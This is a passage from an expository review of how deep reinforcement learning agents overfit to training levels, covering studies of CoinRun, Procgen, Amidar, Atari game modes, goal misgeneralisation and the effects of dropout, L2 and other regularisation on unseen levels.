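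With enough training levels, the noisy tests agreed with the test on unseen levels. About 100 levels were enough in the empty rooms, but the mazes with internal walls needed more than 1,000. For a new game, an experimenter can find the right number only by testing on unseen levels, which makes the noisy tests redundant.

### Tying actions to incidental features

In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Song, Jiang and colleagues studied agents that rely on irrelevant parts of the picture. In one example, an agent was rewarded for moving right in Sonic the Hedgehog. It trained on 47 levels and then played 11 unseen ones. Maps of the pixels that most influenced its actions highlighted the score display and timer in the corner, as well as clouds and background textures. All of these change as Sonic advances, so they are correlated with progress.

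To check whether an agent could act on the display alone, Song and colleagues trained one that saw nothing else. It reached a training reward of 5,000, the level at which they stopped training the normal agent. They also trained agents with the display blacked out, which raised the average test reward by 8% for one network (from 1,052 to 1,141) and by 11% for another (from 1,130 to 1,250). The standard deviation between runs was 40. The display therefore reduced test reward somewhat, but it was probably only one of several misleading cues.

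A game like Sonic changes its layout along with its appearance, which makes the causes of overfitting hard to separate. Song and colleagues therefore built artificial levels that differ only in what the agent sees. If $s$ is the true state, the observation in level $\theta$ is

$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big).$$

The function $f$ produces the features shared by every level, $g_\theta$ produces those specific to each level, and $h$ combines them. Since the dynamics and rewards never change, any generalisation gap must come from $g_\theta$.

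An example simplified from a linear control problem in their paper shows how the gap arises. Suppose the state is a single number $s$ and the correct action is also $s$. The agent sees two numbers. The first is always $s$, and the second is $s$ in some levels and $-s$ in others. The agent's action is $w_1$ times the first number plus $w_2$ times the second.

In a training level where both numbers equal $s$, any two weights that add up to 1 give a perfect policy. Gradient descent starting from zero changes both weights equally, so it ends at $w_1 = w_2 = 0.5$. In a level where the second number is $-s$, this policy outputs $0.5s - 0.5s = 0$, whatever the state. Training on both kinds of level would have forced the weights to 1 and 0, the only pair that works in both.

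This is why noise in the actions can't replace variety in the levels. Sticky actions and random starts change which values of $s$ the agent sees, but in the training level the second number still equals $s$ every time, so no amount of this noise teaches the agent to use one input rather than the other.

Song and colleagues proved that in a one-step version of their control problem, gradient descent can't remove the weight on level-specific inputs, so a generalisation gap is unavoidable. In experiments with the full problem, the gap grew roughly with the square root of the number of such inputs.

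### Does a larger network memorise more?

Results differ on whether larger networks memorise more. Song and colleagues ran a memorisation test in which the agent saw only the level-specific part of the observation, so nothing it learned could carry over to other levels. The smallest of three convolutional networks, with about 600,000 weights, could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The middle one, with 622,000 weights, could memorise 2 levels but not 5, and the largest, with 823,000, could not memorise 2. In the mazes, by contrast, larger convolutional networks memorised more.

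Song and colleagues' networks differed in design as well as size. The two that memorised less had residual connections, which let signals skip over layers. Song and colleagues suggest that such designs steer training towards simpler solutions, an effect called implicit regularisation. A network may also fail a memorisation test just because it is hard to train on that task. In their tests on 100 levels of the platform game CoinRun, image-recognition networks that all had a perfect training score of 10 scored from 3.0 to 6.5 on unseen levels, which supports the view that design matters.

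### Altered states in Amidar

*Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee et al., 2018) looked for memorisation within a single level of Amidar, an Atari game similar to Pac-Man. The player moves along a grid of 88 line segments and earns a reward the first time it covers each one. Touching any of the five enemies ends the episode. The game is deterministic, with a fixed starting position and enemies that follow a fixed timetable.

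Witty and colleagues rebuilt the game so that they could edit its state before play began and create situations that the rules allow but that the agent could never have reached in training. Each test changed one thing, such as filling in up to four segments or moving the player to another part of the grid. The agent was an improved version of DQN, trained for about 50 million actions.

In one example, filling in a single segment cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though it left less of the board to complete. Filling segments and moving the player hurt the agent's performance most. The agent mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering any segments.

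Witty and colleagues tested whether the altered boards were simply harder by training a separate agent on each kind of alteration and comparing its score with the original agent's score on the normal board. The new agents reached 94% of that score with an added segment, 90% with the player moved, 77% with segments filled in and 74% with one enemy shifted along its path, so most of these boards were quite playable. With enemies removed, however, the specially trained agent reached only 14%, which makes the original agent's failure in that test hard to interpret.

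The original agent also consistently overestimated the reward it would get from unfamiliar states, whereas its errors on the normal board were small and centred on zero. Its value estimates therefore did not indicate that it was about to fail.

Beginning each training episode with 50 random actions nearly doubled the agent's reward on the altered Amidar boards. Random starts seemed to help less in the mazes, where the test changed more of the environment. Amidar's board stays almost the same between training and testing, so random starts supply much of the variety the agent needs. An unseen maze has new walls and objects, which no starting position in an old maze can provide. Witty and colleagues also found that training until the score stopped improving made generalisation slightly worse, and that halving the fully connected layers improved it. Song and colleagues, however, found that larger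 networks generalised better.

### Continuous control and natural images

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau were more optimistic. They concluded from simulated control tasks that deep reinforcement learning generalises well once the training seeds are varied enough. Thrower needed few training seeds, and about ten were enough in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-link pendulum. Agents also generalised well in Reacher, where a two-link arm has to touch a target.

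They also tested agents with random rewards, dividing the states into three bands and multiplying the reward in each band by a random number between −1 and 1 that depended on the seed. In Cartpole, a pole-balancing task, agents trained on one seed learned the random rewards. Agents trained on 100 seeds learned the true reward instead, as long as any of it was left to learn.

Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute this to limited network capacity. But 100 seeds with three bands involve only 300 random numbers, which a network with layers of 512 units should be able to store easily. A likelier reason is that the agent saw only the position and motion of the cart and pole, which reveal little about which seed is running. The maze agents saw the whole layout, so they could recognise each level and recall its rewards.

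Training on many seeds helped less when the test environment changed in ways that no training seed had included. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau added random noise to the observations in Thrower at test time. Without noise, the agent trained on 100 seeds scored about 49 points more than the agent trained on one seed. At the highest noise level, the difference fell to about 21 points.

Agents overfitted more when the observations came from natural data, as in the hidden-digit task. Results were similar for small photographs of animals and vehicles. When the digits had random labels, a larger network memorised all 10,000 training pictures. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau attribute the difference to simulators having little noise and few misleading patterns. If so, a few seeds may be enough in Thrower because it contains so little to memorise, and agents that learn from camera images should need many more.

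### Tests of more recent agents

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) provide the strongest recent evidence in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They built variations of Atari games that are mostly easier than the originals. In their version of Freeway, for example, the cars stand still. Farebrother and colleagues had tested agents on other modes of Atari games, but some of the changes made the games harder, so a lower score didn't necessarily mean that the agent had learned the wrong thing.

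Several kinds of agent, including DQN and PPO, trained for 200 million frames with a stickiness of 0.25 and then played about 30 variations of 17 games. Every kind scored significantly lower on the variations. The drop was smallest, about 20%, for agents that first convert the screen into a list of objects. IMPALA, an agent with a larger convolutional network, still averaged above expert human level. For comparison, 128 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes and then played both the original and a variation. They adapted far better than the agents.

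In Pong, the computer-controlled opponent moves its paddle up and down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. Agents learn to use this cue, and their scores fall when the opponent stands still after returning the ball. Maps of influential pixels had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as though the agent was tracking the ball properly. Sticky actions couldn't have prevented agents from learning the cue, since the opponent follows the ball regardless of how reliably the agent's own paddle responds.

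Other recent work shows the same pattern on different tasks. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent without a planning component did well on its 50 training tasks and poorly on new ones, which the thesis attributes to memorisation. Skipper, an agent that plans ahead, generalised significantly better, although it behaved less than optimally on the training tasks. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained PPO on simulated robots with fixed physics. The training score rose and levelled off, while scores on robots with altered physical parameters improved early and then stalled or became unstable. In both cases, the low test scores are only indirect evidence of memorisation, because an agent can also fail when a new task requires something its training didn't cover.

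The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says an agent can also overfit to traffic patterns and simulator bugs. For agents that manage computer networks, it recommends holding out both random seeds and whole scenarios, such as link failures and days of heavy load.

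## Testing agents on levels they have not seen

Holding out levels is easy when a program builds them from seeds, because the same seed always produces the same level. In the platform game CoinRun, the generator first picks a random difficulty from 1 to 3. It then draws the number of sections, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear, with odds that depend on the difficulty.

Two ranges of seeds are then enough to define a training set and a test set. For example, *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains agents on seeds 0 to 199 of each game in the Procgen suite and tests them on seeds from 200 upwards. Drawing test seeds at random also works if the game has enough possible seeds. CoinRun has $2^{32}$ seeds, about 4.3 billion, so a random test seed has about a 1 in 8.6 million chance of being in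 a training set of 500.

A new seed doesn't guarantee a new level. A generator that can build only a few layouts will repeat them, so an agent could get a high test score by memorizing the training levels.

### Generated levels and hand-made ones

In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) wrote level generators for four simple arcade games. Each generator has a difficulty setting between 0 and 1. Harder levels contain more enemies or more objects to collect, and their layouts are harder to navigate. The generators can build about $10^8$ levels at low difficulty and $10^{24}$ at high difficulty. Each game also comes with five levels designed by hand.

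In Justesen and colleagues' version of Zelda, the player has to pick up a key and leave through a door without being killed. They trained agents with A2C, an older algorithm that, like PPO, adjusts action probabilities using estimated advantages. Some agents trained on one or four hand-made levels, while others got a newly generated level in every episode. The table shows average scores over four training runs, after 60 million steps unless another number is given.

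| Training levels | Generated, difficulty 0.5 | Generated, difficulty 1 | Hand-made level 0 | Hand-made level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made level 0 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 6.97 | −0.58 |
| Hand-made levels 0 to 3 | 1.98 | 2.37 | 6.95 | 1.91 |
| Generated, difficulty 0.5 | 3.45 | 4.00 | 2.21 | 0.15 |
| Generated, difficulty 1 | 0.27 | 3.56 | 2.40 | −0.62 |
| Generated, difficulty 1 (100 million steps) | 3.05 | 4.38 | 2.49 | −0.29 |
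| *No training, random actions* | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| *Highest possible score* | 4.40 | 6.87 | 8.00 | 8.00 |

The agent trained on level 0 nearly mastered that level but did worse than random play on level 4. Training on four levels helped only a little.

The results for difficulty are less clear-cut. The agent trained at difficulty 1 failed on the easier levels after 60 million steps, scoring 0.27, but scored 3.05 on them after 100 million. The agent trained at difficulty 0.5 coped with the harder levels throughout, and at 60 million steps it even beat the agent that had trained on them. An agent trained at one difficulty sometimes fails at another, and whether it does can depend on how long it trains.

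Transfer to the hand-made levels varied a lot between games. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems and dodges bullets, an agent trained at difficulty 1 earned 45% to 76% of the maximum on the hand-made levels, about as much as on generated ones (63% to 67%). This result comes from a single training run. In Boulderdash, a digging game, the figures were 10% to 20% on hand-made levels and 28% on generated levels of difficulty 1. In Frogs, a version of Frogger, the best agent won 57% of the hardest generated levels and none of the hand-made ones.

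To find out why, Justesen and colleagues generated 1,000 levels per game, reduced each layout to a point on a two-dimensional map, and added the hand-made levels to the map. The hand-made Solarfox levels were inside clusters of generated ones, while all the hand-made Boulderdash levels were distant outliers. This supports the idea that transfer depends on whether the generator can build levels like the test levels. Frogs fits this idea less well. One hand-made level has a river on the starting row, which the generator never builds, but the agent also failed on the other four, which were close to a cluster of generated levels.

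### CoinRun with 100 levels and with an unlimited supply

The most detailed measurements of how many levels an agent needs come from CoinRun. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on eight sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and on a ninth set that was unlimited. Every agent trained with PPO for 256 million steps. They ran the experiment five times with fresh training sets and averaged each score over 10,000 episodes of the final agent.

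Each agent used one of two networks. Nature-CNN has three convolutional layers and comes from earlier work on Atari games. IMPALA-CNN is deeper and has residual connections. Both received the screen image, with two small squares painted in the corner to show the character's speed. The discount factor was 0.999, because a good player needs 50 to 500 steps to finish a level. With this factor, a coin 500 steps away counts 0.61 times as much as an immediate one, compared with 0.007 times under the more common factor of 0.99.

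The coin is the only reward, so the scores below amount to the percentage of episodes in which the agent reached it.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, unseen levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 99.39 | 66.58 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 99.16 | 80.25 |
| 1,000 | 95.70 | 72.51 | 97.71 | 84.84 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 97.70 | 95.87 |
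| 8,000 | 88.94 | 84.02 | 98.13 | 97.29 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 98.04 | 97.77 |
| unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 98.11 | 98.29 |

The IMPALA-CNN agent trained on 500 levels failed in 0.84% of training episodes and 19.75% of test episodes. With unlimited training levels, each network's training and test scores differed by less than the spread between runs.

With 100 training levels, agents using either network reached about 67% of the coins in unseen levels. With 4,000, IMPALA-CNN was ahead by 17.5 percentage points. A better network seems to help only if the training levels are varied enough. Cobbe and colleagues later used the 500-level set to compare dropout with other kinds of regularisation, because agents overfit enough on it for an improvement to show.

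Agents needed more training levels to generalise in RandomMazes than in CoinRun. In RandomMazes, the agent looks for the exit of a square maze between 3 and 25 cells wide and sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. Because this requires memory, Cobbe and colleagues added an LSTM, a network layer that carries information from one step to the next. After 256 million steps on 1,000 mazes, the agent scored 92.09 in training and 68.13 on unseen mazes (averages of three runs). With 16,000 mazes, the scores were 99.19 and 87.49, a gap of almost 12 points, whereas IMPALA-CNN had practically no gap in CoinRun with that many levels. The gap in RandomMazes closed at 128,000 mazes. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that the need to remember earlier observations makes generalising harder, but they didn't test this separately.

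### Why training scores can rise as levels are added

In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score, because the network has more to fit. Nature-CNN's training score in CoinRun also falls as the number of training levels grows, from 99.45 to 88.94, and then recovers slightly. In RandomMazes, however, the training score rises with the number of mazes.

The effect is largest in CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins scattered over larger levels. Each coin is worth 1 point, and collecting them all earns 9 more. After 2 billion steps, agents trained on 100 levels averaged 14.04 in training and 2.22 on unseen levels. With 1,600 levels, the training score fell to 10.36 and the test score rose to 8.91. Both scores then rose with more levels, reaching 15.96 and 15.89 with unlimited levels.

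With 100 levels, the agent spends 20 million steps on each, enough to learn a separate solution for every one. With 1,600 levels, it has only 1.25 million steps for each, and its training score is lower. Cobbe and colleagues attribute the later rise in training score to an implicit curriculum. Random levels vary in difficulty, and with enough of them the agent learns skills on easy levels that also work on hard ones. Once learning carries over between training levels, a larger training set improves the training score as well as the test score.

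Two other experiments fit this explanation. In the first, the Procgen paper trained PPO on a single very hard level in each of eight games. The agent had still found no reward after 200 million steps, although PPO learns the same games when the levels vary.

Justesen and colleagues used an explicit curriculum that started at difficulty 0, rose by 0.01 after every win and fell by 0.01 after every loss. In Frogs, the agent trained this way won 57% of the hardest generated levels, while an agent trained only on those levels won none. In Boulderdash, however, the curriculum agent never got past a difficulty of about 0.2 and performed worse than one trained on hard levels from the start.

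The CoinRun-Platforms agents hadn't finished learning. With unlimited levels, the average score took about 6 billion steps to level off at 20. The rising scores therefore show that agents with more levels had made more progress after 2 billion steps. Given more time, an agent with 1,600 levels might have caught up in training.

### Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the CoinRun approach to a set of 16 games called Procgen. The set has platform games (CoinRun, Ninja, Climber and Jumper), maze games (Maze, Heist and Chaser), dodging and shooting games (StarPilot, Bossfight, Plunder, Dodgeball and CaveFlyer), and four others (Miner, Leaper, FruitBot and BigFish). In Heist, the player collects coloured keys to open matching locks and reach a gem. All 16 games use the same 15 actions and the same image size,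 64 by 64 pixels, so the same training program works for every game.

The standard test of generalisation is to train an agent on 500 levels of a game for 200 million steps and then measure its zero-shot score on unseen levels. This takes about 24 hours per game on a graphics processor. Researchers with less computing power can use an easy mode with 200 training levels and 25 million steps, which takes about 3 hours.

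To average results over games with different scoring, Cobbe and colleagues convert each score $R$ into a normalised score:

$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R - R_{\min}}{R_{\max} - R_{\min}}.$$

$R_{\min}$ is the score of an agent trained with its observations blanked out. $R_{\max}$ is usually the best score possible, but in StarPilot and FruitBot it is the score PPO achieved after 8 billion steps. In CoinRun the constants are 5 and 10, so a raw score of 8 becomes $(8-5)/(10-5) = 0.6$. An $R_{\min}$ of 5 means that an agent that sees nothing still reaches the coin in half the levels. The earlier CoinRun result of 67% on unseen levels is not far above that. The comparison is only rough because the Procgen version of CoinRun leaves out the painted speed squares, which makes it considerably harder.

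Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels to find out how many they need to generalise. Agents strongly overfitted to small sets in almost every game, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance. The researchers chose 500 levels for the standard test because generalisation starts to appear at around that size. In a few games, the gap was small at 500 levels only because the agent played badly on both training and test levels.

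Cobbe and colleagues also presented levels in a fixed order, as Atari games do. The agent always began on the same level and moved to the next when it succeeded. In most games it became competent at the first several levels. When they shuffled the order at test time, they found that the agent had learned almost nothing that worked elsewhere.

Larger networks generalised better in Procgen as well. Versions of IMPALA-CNN with two or four times as many channels scored higher on unseen levels, and Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train.

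### Comparing a score with random play

An agent that has learned nothing also has a small generalization gap. In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, Keshari (2026) therefore proposes reporting the gap alongside a random floor, which is the score of an agent that picks actions at random on the same levels.

Keshari trained PPO on 200 easy levels of eight Procgen games and tested the agents on 100 others. During testing, an agent can either sample actions from its policy's probabilities, as it did in training, or always take the most probable action, which is often called greedy play. The table shows scores on unseen levels for four of the eight games.

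| Game | Random floor | Sampled actions | Most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In Miner, the same trained network scores five times as much as a random agent when it samples its actions, but only about half as much as a random agent when it always takes the most probable action. This is probably because an agent that always takes the most probable action can get stuck repeating one its policy only slightly prefers, while sampling eventually gets it out.

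Heist shows why the gap between scores on training and unseen levels should be read alongside the random-play score. The agent's score on unseen levels was indistinguishable from random play. Longer training, up to 25 million steps, did not change that score, and the gap widened only because the score on training levels rose to 6.94, well above the random-play score of 3.54 on those levels.

Keshari also checked the code of twelve earlier Procgen projects. Eleven of them tested on unseen levels, and all eleven sampled their PPO-style agents' actions, nine without an explicit setting in the test code. This doesn't make their results wrong, since they sampled on both training and test levels. The Miner result may be an extreme case, because most of the runs lasted 8 million steps, about a third of the recommended number, and the two rules give nearly the same result once a policy strongly prefers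 one action.

### Benchmarks in use in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use Procgen, usually in easy mode. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses recordings from 200 levels of games such as CoinRun and Maze to train a world model, a network that predicts what happens next in the game. The agent trains inside these predictions and then plays unseen levels of the real game.

Researchers who test on the same 16 games for years also risk adjusting their methods to those games. The organisers of a 2020 competition guarded against this by creating four extra games for the evaluation (*Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern about benchmarks in general. It lists nine that researchers mainly use to study generalisation in reinforcement learning, and nearly all of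 them consist of video games or robot tasks.

Building2Building, a benchmark by Taboga and colleagues, has agents control the heating and ventilation of simulated buildings. A generator varies the size, insulation and climate of six types of building, from single houses to medium-sized offices, to produce 6,000 environments with separate training and test sets. The benchmark has four kinds of test, which change the goal, the building's physics, the equipment the agent controls, or the type of building, whereas a Procgen seed changes a level's layout and appearance but never the rules or the available actions. In one test, an agent that has learned to set only the air flow in a small office must also set the air temperature, which raises its number of controls from 5 to 10. Taboga and colleagues divide each agent's score by that of a conventional controller.

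Seeds also don't let an experimenter choose what changes. Going from seed 200 to seed 201 may alter the enemies, the background and the layout at once. *Data Deletion Can Help in Adaptive RL* (2026) uses CARL, a benchmark that lets the user set the features of each environment directly. An experimenter can then vary one feature at a time and find out which change causes an agent to fail.

### The moved coin

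In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent that always heads right therefore does as well as one that looks for the coin, and testing on levels generated from new seeds doesn't distinguish the two.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels, ten times as many as it takes to close the gap between training and test performance in most Procgen games. They then moved the coin to a random reachable place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent remains competent in the new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward.

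The score alone can hide this failure, because an agent heading right often hits the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment in which a trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A script that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and to the right got it in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better.

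In training, the coin always stood next to a wall, so the agent could have learned to head for the wall rather than simply to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this with levels that had an end wall the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time. Its value estimates, however, peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference to them. The agent's policy and value function had thus each learned a different, incorrect substitute for the coin.

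Adding a few training levels of a different kind helps, though adding more of the same kind wouldn't. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in the level.

Mazes seem to need more variety. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it still went to that corner after they moved the cheese. They then let the cheese appear in a larger and larger area around the corner during training. The agent kept relying on location until the area was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese.

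### Predicting which goal an agent will pursue

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, which it could find by looking for either the colour or the shape. When they then offered it a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to look for the colour rather than the shape.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict such choices. They used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, in a new maze each episode. They then trained some of the agents on a second object. They tested each of the 108 agents 100 times on every possible pair of 24 objects, 276 pairs in all. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had trained on.

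The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent. In 89.7% of the pairs they had left out, these scores correctly predicted which of the two objects the agent would reach more often. Shape generally mattered more than colour. An agent's first goal also continued to influence it after it was trained on the second.

Their explanation is that an agent learns a value for each feature. In a simplified version of their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises the values of that goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level, and features that stand out more gain more value. Suppose the fixed level is 5 and shape gains four times as much as colour.

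| Training | Value of blue | Value of red | Value of cross | Blue cross | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses only | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Blue crosses only | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Blue crosses, then red crosses | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.8 | 5 |

After the first stage of the two-stage training, a red cross is already worth 4, because it is a cross. The second stage can add only 1 more point, and only 0.2 of that goes to red. In the model, the odds of choosing one object over another are $e$ to the power of the difference in their values, so this agent picks a blue cross about 2.2 times as often as a red one, even though it trained on red crosses last. The numbers are invented, but Brown and Young found both underlying effects in their agents. Features of the first goal kept their value, and a feature that both goals shared left less value for the new feature.

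In the full model, training on one feature can also change the value of another. The model has 57 parameters for 298 agents, a larger group that includes agents trained with distracting objects in the maze. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained in one stage, it still predicted the choices of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences between agents.

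Brown and Young attribute the preference for shape to the convolutional networks they used, in line with earlier research on such networks. But the agent that chose the yellow gem for its colour also had a convolutional network. Image size may be one reason for the difference, since Procgen's images are 64 pixels wide and Brown and Young's are 128, and small shapes are harder to tell apart in smaller images. Brown and Young also trained each agent only once and used a single network design, so the preference for shape may not hold in other games.

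## What dropout did in the first tests on unseen environments

Two early studies tested whether dropout helps agents play in environments held out from training. Farebrother and colleagues added dropout and L2 regularisation to DQN and tested it on unfamiliar versions of Atari games. Cobbe and colleagues tried dropout and several other methods with PPO in CoinRun.

### Atari games in unfamiliar modes

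The Atari 2600 console had switches that changed the rules of a game or made it harder. Researchers refer to the settings by number, so "m1d0" means mode 1 at difficulty 0. The modes make convenient test environments because the game's designers, rather than the experimenters, decided what would change.

Farebrother and colleagues trained DQN for 50 million frames in the default mode of four games: Freeway, Breakout, Space Invaders and Hero, in which the player flies through mine shafts to rescue trapped miners. They then tested the agents in other modes without further training.

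In Freeway, test scores rose at first and then fell as the agent continued training in the default mode. This is better evidence of overfitting than a low final score, which could simply mean that the new mode contains something the agent has never had to deal with, such as buses. That would not explain why the agent got worse at handling the same unfamiliar traffic. Stopping training early would have preserved some of its earlier ability, but an experimenter can choose when to stop only by looking at scores in other modes, which then no longer count as unseen.

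Farebrother and colleagues then trained agents with dropout and L2 regularisation together. They used a dropout rate of 0.05 in the convolutional layers and 0.1 in the fully connected part of the network. These rates are low, but the noise accumulates across layers. If dropout acts on three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, a signal that passes through one unit in each survives with probability $0.95^3 \times 0.9$, or about 0.77.

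| Game and mode | No regularisation | Dropout and L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway m1d0 | 0.2 | 5.8 |
| Freeway m4d0 | 15.8 | 20.6 |
| Breakout m12d0 | 43.4 | 31.0 |

The two Freeway gains are similar, at 5.6 and 4.8 crossings, although the first multiplies the score by 29 and the second by 1.3. DQN made 32.2 crossings in ordinary Freeway after the same number of frames when Machado and colleagues tested it against the Brute, so an agent that scores 5.8 still plays badly, though slightly better than one that gets stuck. In Breakout, regularisation lowered the test score by 29%.

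### Fine-tuning in the new mode

An agent that fails in a new mode may still have learned something useful for it. To find out, Farebrother and colleagues fine-tuned agents trained in the default mode by continuing their training in the new one. This measures how good a starting point the first stage of training provides, unlike a zero-shot test, which allows no training in the new mode.

Regularisation helped more here. In Hero m1d0, fine-tuned agents scored 4,104.6 if their training in the default mode had included dropout and L2, and 496.7 if it had not. This may be because the early layers of the regularised network had learned to detect things that matter in both modes, while the last layers still converted them into the wrong action values. The agent would then fail at first in the new mode but improve quickly, because it had already learned most of what it needed.

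L2 regularisation alone could also explain this result, because it keeps the weights small and a network with small weights may be easier to retrain. Both groups of agents had started training in the default mode, so the comparison doesn't show whether fine-tuning works better than training a new agent in the new mode.

### Two changes at once

The scores in the table don't show how much of each change is due to dropout. Write $S_{00}$ for the score without regularisation, $S_{10}$ for dropout alone, $S_{01}$ for L2 alone and $S_{11}$ for both. The total change is then

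$$S_{11} - S_{00} = (S_{10} - S_{00}) + (S_{01} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}).$$

The first term is the effect of dropout, the second is the effect of L2, and the third is any additional effect of combining them. A gain of 5.6 crossings could come entirely from L2, with dropout adding nothing, or L2 could help enough to outweigh harm from dropout.

According to Hausknecht and Wagener, Farebrother and colleagues noted that dropout slowed training, and that agents typically needed more iterations to compete with the unregularised baseline. An agent with dropout may therefore have learned less after 50 million frames than one without it. This might account for part of the drop in Breakout, though it is just as possible that dropout harmed what the agent learned.

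### Dropout and L2 in CoinRun

Cobbe and colleagues tested dropout and L2 separately on the 500-level training set. Their unregularised IMPALA-CNN agent trained on that set scored about 18 percentage points lower on unseen levels than an agent with unlimited training levels, so regularisation had about that much to recover.

Cobbe and colleagues varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.25 in one set of runs and the strength of the L2 penalty from 0 to $2.5 \times 10^{-4}$ in the other. The best values were a dropout rate of 0.1 and a penalty of $10^{-4}$. Both methods noticeably reduced the generalisation gap, but dropout reduced it less. They present the dropout results as a plot without exact scores.

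Hausknecht and Wagener report that dropout and L2 regularization improved performance on the held-out levels and slightly lowered it on the training levels, which narrowed the gap between the two.

Agents with dropout trained for 512 million steps and those with L2 for 256 million, because dropout takes longer to converge. This difference makes it hard to say exactly how much better L2 is. The extra steps gave the dropout agents time to learn the game despite the noise, but also more time to overfit. In a separate experiment, the unregularised agent began to overfit after about 200 million steps. Dropout may therefore look more helpful when compared with an unregularised agent trained for 512 million steps than with one that stopped earlier, because the first has had longer to get worse on new levels. L2 compares better when computing time is fixed, since it gave the larger benefit in half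 as many steps.

### How far the CoinRun result can be trusted

Each result is an average over three runs on the same 500 levels. The spread between runs therefore reflects luck in training but not the choice of levels, and a few unusual levels could favour one method over another. This would be easy to check, because Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues explain in the instructions for the CoinRun code how to train on the same 500 levels or draw a different set.

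The test levels are also all hard, whereas the training levels cover the whole range of difficulty. This difference could explain part of an agent's gap between training and test performance. It shouldn't affect the ranking of the methods much, since every method was tested on the same kind of levels.

Choosing the best dropout rate by its test score also makes dropout look better than it is, though a rough calculation suggests that this bias is small. Suppose Cobbe and colleagues tried six equally good rates. The test scores of unregularised agents trained on 500 levels had a standard deviation of 1.07 points between runs, so an average of three runs would have a standard error of about $1.07/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.62$. The best of six such averages would typically lie about 1.27 standard errors, or 0.8 points, above the true value. This bias could account for a measured benefit of one point,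 but not one of several points.

The same problem is harder to avoid in Atari games than in CoinRun. CoinRun can generate a fresh set of levels for choosing the dropout rate and another for the final test. An Atari game has only a few modes, so each mode used for tuning leaves one fewer for testing.

### Altering the image and normalising the network

Cobbe and colleagues also tested two other methods from image recognition. The first, data augmentation, alters the training images so that the network can't rely on exact pixels. They covered several rectangles of different sizes in each observation, each with a random colour. This is a slightly modified version of a method called Cutout. It closely resembles domain randomisation, which robotics researchers use to prepare robots trained in simulation for the real world.

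Data augmentation hides information in the image, while dropout hides it inside the network. A coloured rectangle drawn over the image may cover a cloud that identifies the level, or it may cover the coin. Dropout might remove part of the signal that represents the cloud even though the cloud is still visible.

The second method was batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in a layer using their mean and spread over a batch of observations. Cobbe and colleagues added it after every convolutional layer. During training, they used the statistics of the current batch, so the network's output for one image depended slightly on the other images in the batch. They used a moving average instead during testing.

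Both methods clearly improved scores on unseen levels. Cobbe and colleagues expected other forms of data augmentation to work about as well, but thought the benefit of each would vary between environments. For example, if two enemies can be told apart only by colour, randomising the colours would hide information the agent needs.

### Random actions and the entropy bonus

The largest improvements came from making the agent behave more randomly. Cobbe and colleagues did this in two ways, each with 512 million steps of training. In one, the environment had a probability $\epsilon$ of replacing the agent's action with a random one at each step.

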